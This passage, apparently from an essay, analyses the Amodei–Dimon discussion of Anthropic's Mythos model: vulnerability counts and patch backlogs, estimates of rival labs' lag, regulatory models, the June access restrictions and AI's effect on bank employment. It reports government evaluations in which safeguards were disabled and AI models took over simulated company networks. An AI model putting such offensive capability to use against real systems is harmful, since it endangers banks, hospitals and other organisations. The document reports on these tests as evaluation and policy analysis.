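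Reporters disagreed about another of Dimon's remarks. Banking Dive interpreted it as a call for Amodei to release more details about Mythos. American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'* interpreted it as praise for Anthropic for giving people a chance to study the model. The second reading is more likely, because Dimon's bank had been testing Mythos for weeks.

### Amodei's race against rival laboratories

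Amodei argued that defenders had to repair the flaws Mythos could find before other companies built equally capable models. Once attackers have such a model, they can find the same flaws.

He illustrated the model's progress with flaws found in the web browser Firefox. According to Lichtenberg, he said an earlier Claude model had found roughly 20 and Mythos almost 300, though American Banker puts the earlier model's total at about 30. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, giving the exact numbers as 22 and 271. Some of this twelvefold increase may have come from Mozilla's growing experience with the method.

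Amodei also said that Anthropic had identified tens of thousands of flaws elsewhere and that "only a small fraction have been fixed". On 22 May Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and inspect, had found another 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which Mythos rated as serious.

Human experts had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported that, among findings assessed by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Amodei's total was therefore fair as a count of possible flaws. The number of dangerous ones was much smaller, but still in the thousands.

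The security expert Bruce Schneier disputed that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Anthropic had a good reason for some of the secrecy, because publishing unrepaired flaws would help criminals, but outsiders could not check its numbers. The British government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Those simulations tested how well models exploit flaws, so Schneier could still be right that other models were as good at finding them.

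Amodei guessed that other American laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese ones six to twelve. On that estimate, counting from 5 May, the American laboratories would catch up between early June and early August 2026, and the Chinese ones between November 2026 and May 2027.

His estimate for the American laboratories was, if anything, too long. In April, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, reports had put OpenAI about six months behind. But Lichtenberg pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already available on the day of the briefing, had done almost as well as Mythos in a British government test of a complete cyberattack. On that test, OpenAI was less than a month behind, counting from the announcement of Mythos.

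By December it had gone well past that level. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that the two OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute switched off their safeguards for the test, and nobody was defending the network.

The Chinese estimate is more important because Chinese laboratories often publish their models for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic can block a suspicious user, but nobody can block someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computers. The Chinese estimate is also harder to check. Chinese models came close to the leading American ones on several general tests in 2026, but those tests don't measure hacking.

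### Why repairs take so long

Dimon said that companies once had a week or two to install a patch, and that "now you say it's got to be like minutes". Attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch fixed, and then attack anyone who hasn't installed it. AI makes that comparison much faster. But a bank that installs a patch within minutes has no time to test it, and a faulty patch can bring down the bank's systems.

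Anthropic said that developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos. Some open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

The backlog grew after the briefing. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to a notice on its dashboard quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). Between those dates, it sent more than six reports for every new patch it learned of, and the number of reported flaws without a known patch roughly tripled to about 4,500.

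Those totals overstate the danger somewhat. Developers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings by September. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data about software flaws, also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repairs when its detailed list showed 202. Even so, six months after Amodei spoke, Anthropic could confirm repairs for only about one reported flaw in eight. Six months was his shortest estimate of how long the Chinese laboratories would need to catch up.

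Companies repair their own code faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 Firefox flaws, and Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Dimon thought JPMorgan could deal with its own applications in "a year or so", or by about May 2027. JPMorgan would then finish just in time by Amodei's longest estimate for China, but six months late by his shortest.

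Dimon also proposed that the big banks work together to patch the open-source programs they all use. Smaller banks would benefit too, since they rely on many of the same programs and have far fewer engineers. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said a few days before the briefing that banks of all sizes were worried about access to Mythos. Anthropic added 150 organisations to Glasswing on 2 June. Six days later, in a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2026), Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Dimon and five other bank chiefs how they were sharing what Mythos found with other American institutions.

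Dimon called the added risk "a temporary thing". Amodei expected "a better world on the other side", because developers can use models like Mythos to write safer software from the start. They are probably right about the long run. But after Mozilla had searched Firefox with one Claude model, the next model found 271 more flaws. If each new model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, the dangerous period will last as long as models keep improving quickly.

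### What defence does to the return on AI

Dimon said in May that JPMorgan had hundreds of people working full time to strengthen its systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Dimon Warns Of Broad Mythos Access, Calling It A Real Issue*. If 500 people cost $300,000 each a year, including overheads, the bank would spend $150 million a year on this work, or 7.5% of the $2 billion it says AI saves. S&P Global reported that Goldman Sachs was also speeding up its security investment, and that Sergio Ermotti, the chief executive of the Swiss bank UBS, said the problem needed "a lot of investments and resources".

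Most of this cost should not affect whether a bank buys Claude, because criminals will use AI against the bank either way and it will have to pay for defence. The only security risk that should affect the decision is the extra risk from the bank's own AI agents, which need access to its systems.

Any estimate of what AI is worth to banks or to society should include the full cost of any cybercrime it adds. Anthropic estimates, with considerable uncertainty, that cybercrime costs around $500 billion a year worldwide. If AI raised that by a tenth, it would add $50 billion a year in losses, well over half of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in October. AI also helps defenders. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

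AI companies also earn some revenue from defence, but probably not much. Anthropic gave Glasswing participants up to $100 million in free use and set a price for later use of $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. At that price, a scan that reads a billion tokens and writes 100 million costs $37,500, about as much as the engineer in the example above earns in six or seven weeks. Amodei said that Mythos used "a very tiny fraction" of Anthropic's compute and that the company could easily provide ten times as much. Banks will spend far more on people to check and repair flaws than on finding them.

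### Drug approval or car-safety rules

On stage, Amodei and Dimon also discussed a possible executive order that would require AI companies to get approval for new models, much as drug companies need approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Amodei said that the FDA "slows down medical progress a lot" and called it a cautionary tale, though he did not want "a Wild West" either. He preferred the rules for cars, under which American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards and the government can order a recall if a vehicle turns out to be dangerous.

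Amodei later wrote that a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the regulatory process, whereas AI companies release new models every few months or even monthly. He estimated that even a three-month review would erase Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, unless they had to wait too, and a quarter to a half of the lead over Chinese laboratories.

Both men wanted predictability, but Amodei's problem was too few rules. He described the government's handling of Mythos as "a bit of an ad hoc process" that resembled regulation without its consistency, so Anthropic could not know what officials would ask for next time. He wanted one process that applied to every company and covered only the most serious risks. Dimon instead complained of "eight regulators asking us the same damn questions every day" and wanted them to stop duplicating one another's work.

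There is still a good case for approval before release. A faulty car usually harms a few people at a time, and its maker can recall the other cars for repair. Hackers could use a dangerous model in thousands of attacks within days, and if its developer has published it for download, no one can recall it. Most of the harm would fall on hospitals, schools and banks, so the developer has too little reason to wait. Anthropic chose to hold Mythos back, but a competitor that needed the revenue might not.

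Requiring approval has drawbacks besides delay. Officials may know too little to judge a model well, or may favour companies they like. Defenders can't use a model still under review to repair their software, though a regulator could allow limited use in the meantime, as Anthropic did with Glasswing. The case for approval is therefore strongest for a short list of dangers that would spread quickly and be hard to reverse.

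### Amodei's change of position and the June restrictions

About five weeks after the briefing, Amodei proposed almost exactly that in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that transparency rules were no longer enough and that AI needed binding regulation. He wanted outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that failed. Axios led with this power in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

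Amodei's new model for regulation was the Federal Aviation Administration, which has to certify an airliner's design before airlines can carry passengers in it. He now favored approval before use, although he still wanted to limit regulation to the gravest risks. He explained the change by saying that Mythos had proved the dangers were real, but Mythos was already four weeks old when he called the FDA a cautionary tale. Anthropic published a legislative proposal alongside the essay, which would have taken time to write, so he may have been closer to this view in May than he told the bankers.

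President Trump had chosen a lighter approach earlier in June. His executive order asked companies to give the government access to their models voluntarily and did not require approval, according to the Miami Herald. But within days of Amodei's essay, the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic cut off access worldwide. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026) traced the order to a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's main suppliers of compute.

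The restrictions lasted 18 days, according to Quartz (2026). Reuters' *JPMorgan CEO Dimon says Anthropic’s Mythos AI risks are a ‘real issue’* (2026) reports that the government lifted them after Anthropic added new safeguards. Officials had used the blocking power Amodei wanted, but without the independent tests and protection against arbitrary decisions he had also wanted. The episode also showed customers that they could suddenly lose a model they relied on. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said it showed the danger of depending too heavily on American suppliers.

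Amodei kept to his new position when critics attacked it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, accused him of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue American driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replied that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. Others said that regulation would help large AI companies shut out smaller ones, and that spreading AI widely was the better protection. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, in a post on 15 August, called this a false choice and argued that institutions such as courts can also keep power from becoming concentrated.

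Dimon's language became stronger over the same months. At a defence summit on 15 July he said "you're giving ballistic missiles to individuals with Mythos" and that access to such models must be controlled. He also said the government was now on top of the problem. The missile comparison leaves out the model's defensive use, which his bank relied on. It suggests that he cared most about who gets a powerful model, but he did not say whether a regulator should have to approve each one.

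On 6 October Dimon said that the risks from AI "went up 10-fold after Mythos", according to Bloomberg's *‘Legitimate concern’* (2026). He probably meant loosely that the danger was much greater. He can't have meant that losses rose tenfold, because ten times Anthropic's estimate of cybercrime losses would be $5 trillion a year, more than 4% of world economic output. He refused to "get hysterical" about whether AI threatened humanity's existence and said the bank was working to fix the problem. He thus took the risk more seriously than he had in April, but his response was still mostly practical.

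Congress had not settled how to regulate advanced AI by early December. Members had put forward three major proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), and each would let the government block dangerous models, as Amodei had asked in June. Only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which Amodei had rejected in May. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The third, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, whereas Amodei's longest estimate of Chinese laboratories' lag was a year.

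## Jobs: whether business returns come from cutting staff or from doing more

A bank that saves its employees' time can profit by employing fewer of them or by getting more work from the same number. In May, Amodei said every company has this choice. According to Lichtenberg, he said companies could "do the same thing with less resources", which leads to layoffs, or do more with the resources they have, which "requires creativity".

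Amodei's earlier warning was far more alarming. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said that half of all entry-level office jobs could be lost within one to five years and that unemployment could reach 10% to 20%. He thought finance was among the industries at risk, and he wanted AI companies and the government to stop "sugar-coating" the danger.

Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found the old warning politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon. Amodei was also speaking to customers, who would have to explain their purchase of Claude to their own staff. In his June essay, he wrote that significant and enduring job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", so his milder tone in May probably reflected a change in emphasis more than in opinion.

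### Amdahl's law and the Jevons paradox

Amodei relied on two ideas on stage. One is Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If AI instantly does nine hours of a ten-hour valuation, the analyst still needs an hour for the rest, so output per analyst can rise at most tenfold. If checking the AI's work takes another hour, the gain is fivefold.

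Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time. Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits the overall gain. This explains why a bank still needs analysts, but not how many. Ten analysts who are each ten times as productive can do the work of a hundred, and the bank will keep all ten only if it has a use for that much work.

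His second idea, the Jevons paradox, is about whether it will. In the 19th century, the British economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that total coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found many new uses for cheaper steam power. Torsten Slok of Apollo argues that AI will increase demand for labour in the same way. If lawyers become ten times as productive, legal services get cheaper, people buy more of them, and the country may end up with more lawyers.

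That happens only if demand grows faster than productivity. Economists measure how strongly demand responds to price by its elasticity, e. If productivity rises tenfold and the price falls to a tenth, demand grows by a factor of 10^e, and employment changes by a factor of 10^e ÷ 10. The last column below shows what happens if the price only halves, because sellers keep part of the gain or have other costs.

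| Elasticity of demand | Demand if the price falls to a tenth | Employment if the price falls to a tenth | Employment if the price only halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 32% of before | 14% of before |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged | 20% of before |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as many jobs | 28% of before |

Employment therefore holds steady only if demand also rises tenfold. The last column shows that jobs are lost unless customers get most of the gain, even when demand responds strongly to price, which is less obvious and more worrying. The competition that Dimon expects to hold down banks' margins would therefore help protect their employees' jobs.

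The elasticity of demand also differs widely among a bank's tasks. Cheaper identity checks bring in few extra customers, so demand for them hardly responds to price. Making ten times as many pitchbooks would not lead to ten times as many mergers. Demand for software is more likely to grow as it gets cheaper, because most banks have long lists of programs they want to build or replace. The Jevons argument is therefore weakest for compliance and operations staff, whose work several of Anthropic's templates do.

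### Speed and Dimon's history

Amodei cautioned that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that straining the economy more than usual could cause a "big disruption". If employment in an occupation has to fall to 32% of its old level, as in the first row of the table, a decline spread over twenty years means losing between 5% and 6% of the jobs each year. Retirements and resignations could account for much of that. Over five years, the same decline means losing about 21% a year, which would require mass layoffs.

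Dimon was more optimistic. He cited agriculture, electricity and the internet, and said that capitalist society was "very good at recreating jobs", though not always in a town that loses its factory. Agriculture supports him because new jobs appeared in other industries, not because of the Jevons paradox. People did not eat ten times as much when food became cheap, so most farm jobs disappeared. Dimon could therefore be right about the economy even if banks end up employing far fewer people. His argument depends on workers being able to change industry, which takes longer than learning a new tool.

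Dimon had been gloomier elsewhere. Tauschek and Lang report that he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that AI's effect on work "may go too fast for society" and could lead to civil unrest. In February 2026 he imagined two million displaced truck drivers stocking shelves for $25,000 a year. He did not repeat either warning at Anthropic's event. *Dimon urges calm over fear about AI's impact on jobs* (Revell, 2026) reports that by July he was telling people to "stop being breathless over it".

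### Retraining and wage help

Both men supported government-funded retraining and some form of help for people whose wages fall. Dimon's model was trade adjustment assistance, a federal programme for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. He admitted it had not worked after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), because it was "too hard to get the benefits", but thought government and business could fix that together.

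Congress created the programme in 1962 and expanded it in 1974. Tauschek and Lang date it to NAFTA, which brought a separate version in the 1990s that Congress later merged into the main one. The programme paid for retraining, income support after ordinary unemployment benefits ran out, and some of the costs of looking for work and moving. From 2002 it also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job. In its later form, this covered half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. The programme stopped accepting new applications in July 2022.

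Evaluations of the programme have produced conflicting results. A 2012 study for the Labor Department by the research firm Mathematica found that participants were still earning less after four years than similar workers who had not taken part. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient or strict investigators. He found that workers who got in earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although by the end they were no longer earning more each year. Hyman's result is more convincing because people who choose two years of retraining may have had worse job prospects to begin with, which could have skewed Mathematica's comparison. His result suggests the programme helped those it reached, which is consistent with Dimon's complaint about access.

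AI would make help even harder to get. Workers had to show that trade had contributed importantly to their job losses, and imports are at least recorded. But a bank that uses AI may leave a vacancy unfilled, and the person it would have hired can't apply for help because they haven't lost a job. A programme for workers affected by AI should therefore help people who lose work or pay for any reason.

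Anthropic recommended wage insurance in a policy framework in June. Anthropic (2026) cites American evidence from the trade programme itself that wage insurance gets more people back to work and pays for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment payments. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Anthropic also says that traditional government retraining has a mixed record, but short courses tied to particular employers have raised incomes substantially.

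If the truck driver in Dimon's example had earned $60,000, the old benefits would cover half the loss in pay, or $17,500 a year, and reach their $10,000 limit in about seven months. In 2025 Amodei suggested paying for such help with a tax of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue from their models. On Anthropic's October run-rate of $81 billion, that would raise $2.4 billion a year, or about $1,200 for each of the two million drivers. The tax could pay for a serious programme only if AI revenue became many times larger.

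### What Claude users fear, and what has happened so far

At the briefing, Peter McCrory presented a survey of about 81,000 Claude users. According to EMSNow's *What Do 81,000 AI Users Actually Worry About?*, Anthropic had interviewed them in 159 countries during one week of December 2025. Their second most common worry was jobs and the economy (22.3%), after AI's unreliability (26.7%).

Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) found that people in the quarter of jobs where Claude does the largest share of tasks worried about losing their own job three times as often as people in the lowest quarter. Junior workers worried twice as much as senior ones, according to AI4FIs. Among people whose work AI had not slowed down, those who reported the largest gains in speed were the most worried. Their fear is reasonable, because someone who now finishes a day's work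 in an hour can see that the employer may need fewer people. Managers with similar gains worried much less about their own jobs.

The survey also gives some support to the view that returns come from doing more. Of the users who mentioned a productivity effect, 48% said AI let them do new kinds of work and 40% said it made them faster. But these were people with personal accounts who chose to take part, so they were more likely than most workers to like AI and to keep its benefits for themselves. Anthropic also used Claude to infer many of the things it reports, including people's occupations, career stages and fears, from what they said without asking about them directly, and it could tell the career stage of only about half of them. The results are useful for comparing groups of users, but they can't show how many workers worry about AI or how many will lose their jobs.

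McCrory's later work is better evidence on job losses, and it contradicts the pace of Amodei's 2025 warning. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that McCrory wrote in July that AI had not materially raised American unemployment, which was 4.2% in June. Unemployment had not risen more in the occupations most exposed to Claude than in others, and he did not expect AI to raise the overall rate noticeably within a year. Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not yet been proved wrong.

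McCrory did find that companies were hiring fewer young people into exposed occupations. Unemployment figures by occupation can easily miss this because statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, and graduates who have never worked don't have one.

### What banks have done

The six largest American banks cut about 10,600 jobs in 2025, or 1% of the total, and ended the year with 1.09 million employees, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Eliminated 10,600 Jobs Last Year, Most Since 2016* (2026). They cut over 5,000 more in the first quarter of 2026 while earning $47.3 billion. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that Wells Fargo cut 4,199, Citigroup 2,000 and Bank of America 1,073, while JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley added staff. In the second quarter, the five banks other than JPMorgan cut more than 10,000 jobs, the largest quarterly fall in at least six years, according to 金融界's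 *交易业务狂赚也挡不住“瘦身潮”!美国大型银行裁员速度创六年新高 AI成关键推手* (2026).

The cuts were getting faster, but they came to only about 1.4% of the workforce in six months. AI was only one of the causes. Citigroup's chief executive was trying to raise a poor return to shareholders, and banks were cutting costs long before they used Claude. Wells Fargo's finance chief said that he expected the bank to operate with fewer people and that AI was helping it do so faster. AI probably played that role at several banks.

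The kinds of jobs being cut fit the elasticity argument better than the totals do, because banks need only so much compliance and support work, however cheap it becomes. Citigroup's latest round included teams in regulatory reporting, compliance, identity checks and fraud detection, according to sources quoted in Butcher's *Citi's 2026 layoffs have been more frequent and widespread than we thought* (2026). Barclays planned to remove 5,000 jobs, 60% of them in support functions, according to Butcher's *Only Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and Nomura didn't mention cost cuts*.

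JPMorgan is the best example of the alternative. Dimon said in July that AI had reduced jobs by 30% to 40% in some parts of the bank, according to The Next Web's *Dimon says AI already eliminated 30 to 40 percent of jobs*. But Evident (2026) found that the bank moved those employees to other work and that its total headcount grew over the year. In February Dimon had spoken of "huge redeployment plans", and Business Today (2026) reported that the bank was offering displaced staff other roles. A company this large can do this fairly easily. If one in ten of its roughly 317,000 employees leaves each year, it has almost 32,000 openings to fill.

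Goldman Sachs is harder to classify. Butcher reports in *Goldman Sachs cut some jobs last week. It's that time of year* that it had 47,500 employees at the end of September, which was 800 fewer than a year earlier but 1,300 more than in June, because new graduates had joined. In *Goldman Sachs euphemistically explained yesterday why banking careers aren't what they used*, Butcher quotes its finance chief as saying that Goldman should be able to grow without adding as many people as in the past. His example was lending to hedge funds and other investors, but that grew mainly because Goldman committed more money to it, so the growth was not a return on AI.

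So far, the evidence from large banks points more to cutting staff than to doing more with the same staff. The banks have done more business, but busy markets explain much of the increase, and most of them handled it with fewer people. JPMorgan is a large exception, which shows that a bank can automate heavily without shrinking. Neither approach has produced a large measurable return, since JPMorgan's finance chief could not yet see a material effect of generative AI on earnings.

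Redeployment protects people who already have jobs, but each vacancy a bank fills from within is one fewer for outsiders. A McKinsey partner said banks were cutting their intake of junior analysts by up to two-thirds, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He expected them to keep hiring some graduates, because analysts later become managing directors. Fortune (2026) reported that Bank of America was still taking 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits, though the bank wanted its total headcount to stay flat. Banks' job advertisements for AI roles rose 49% in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Bank AI Job Postings Jump 49% as Agents Go to Work*, but few of those roles would suit a displaced compliance clerk without a lot of retraining.

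JPMorgan's wealth-management arm also expected unfilled vacancies to matter more than layoffs. Rai reports in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* that it published an illustrative scenario in November. In the scenario, AI displaces 24 million knowledge workers worldwide over five years, or 1.3% of them a year. It assumes that half of companies' AI spending replaces workers, and that AI costs half as much as the people it replaces. On those assumptions, every $100 spent on AI would eliminate $100 of wages. If the $850 billion a year that investors need from the data centres of 2026 and 2027 came entirely from companies spending this way, workers would lose $850 billion a year in pay, unless they found other jobs.
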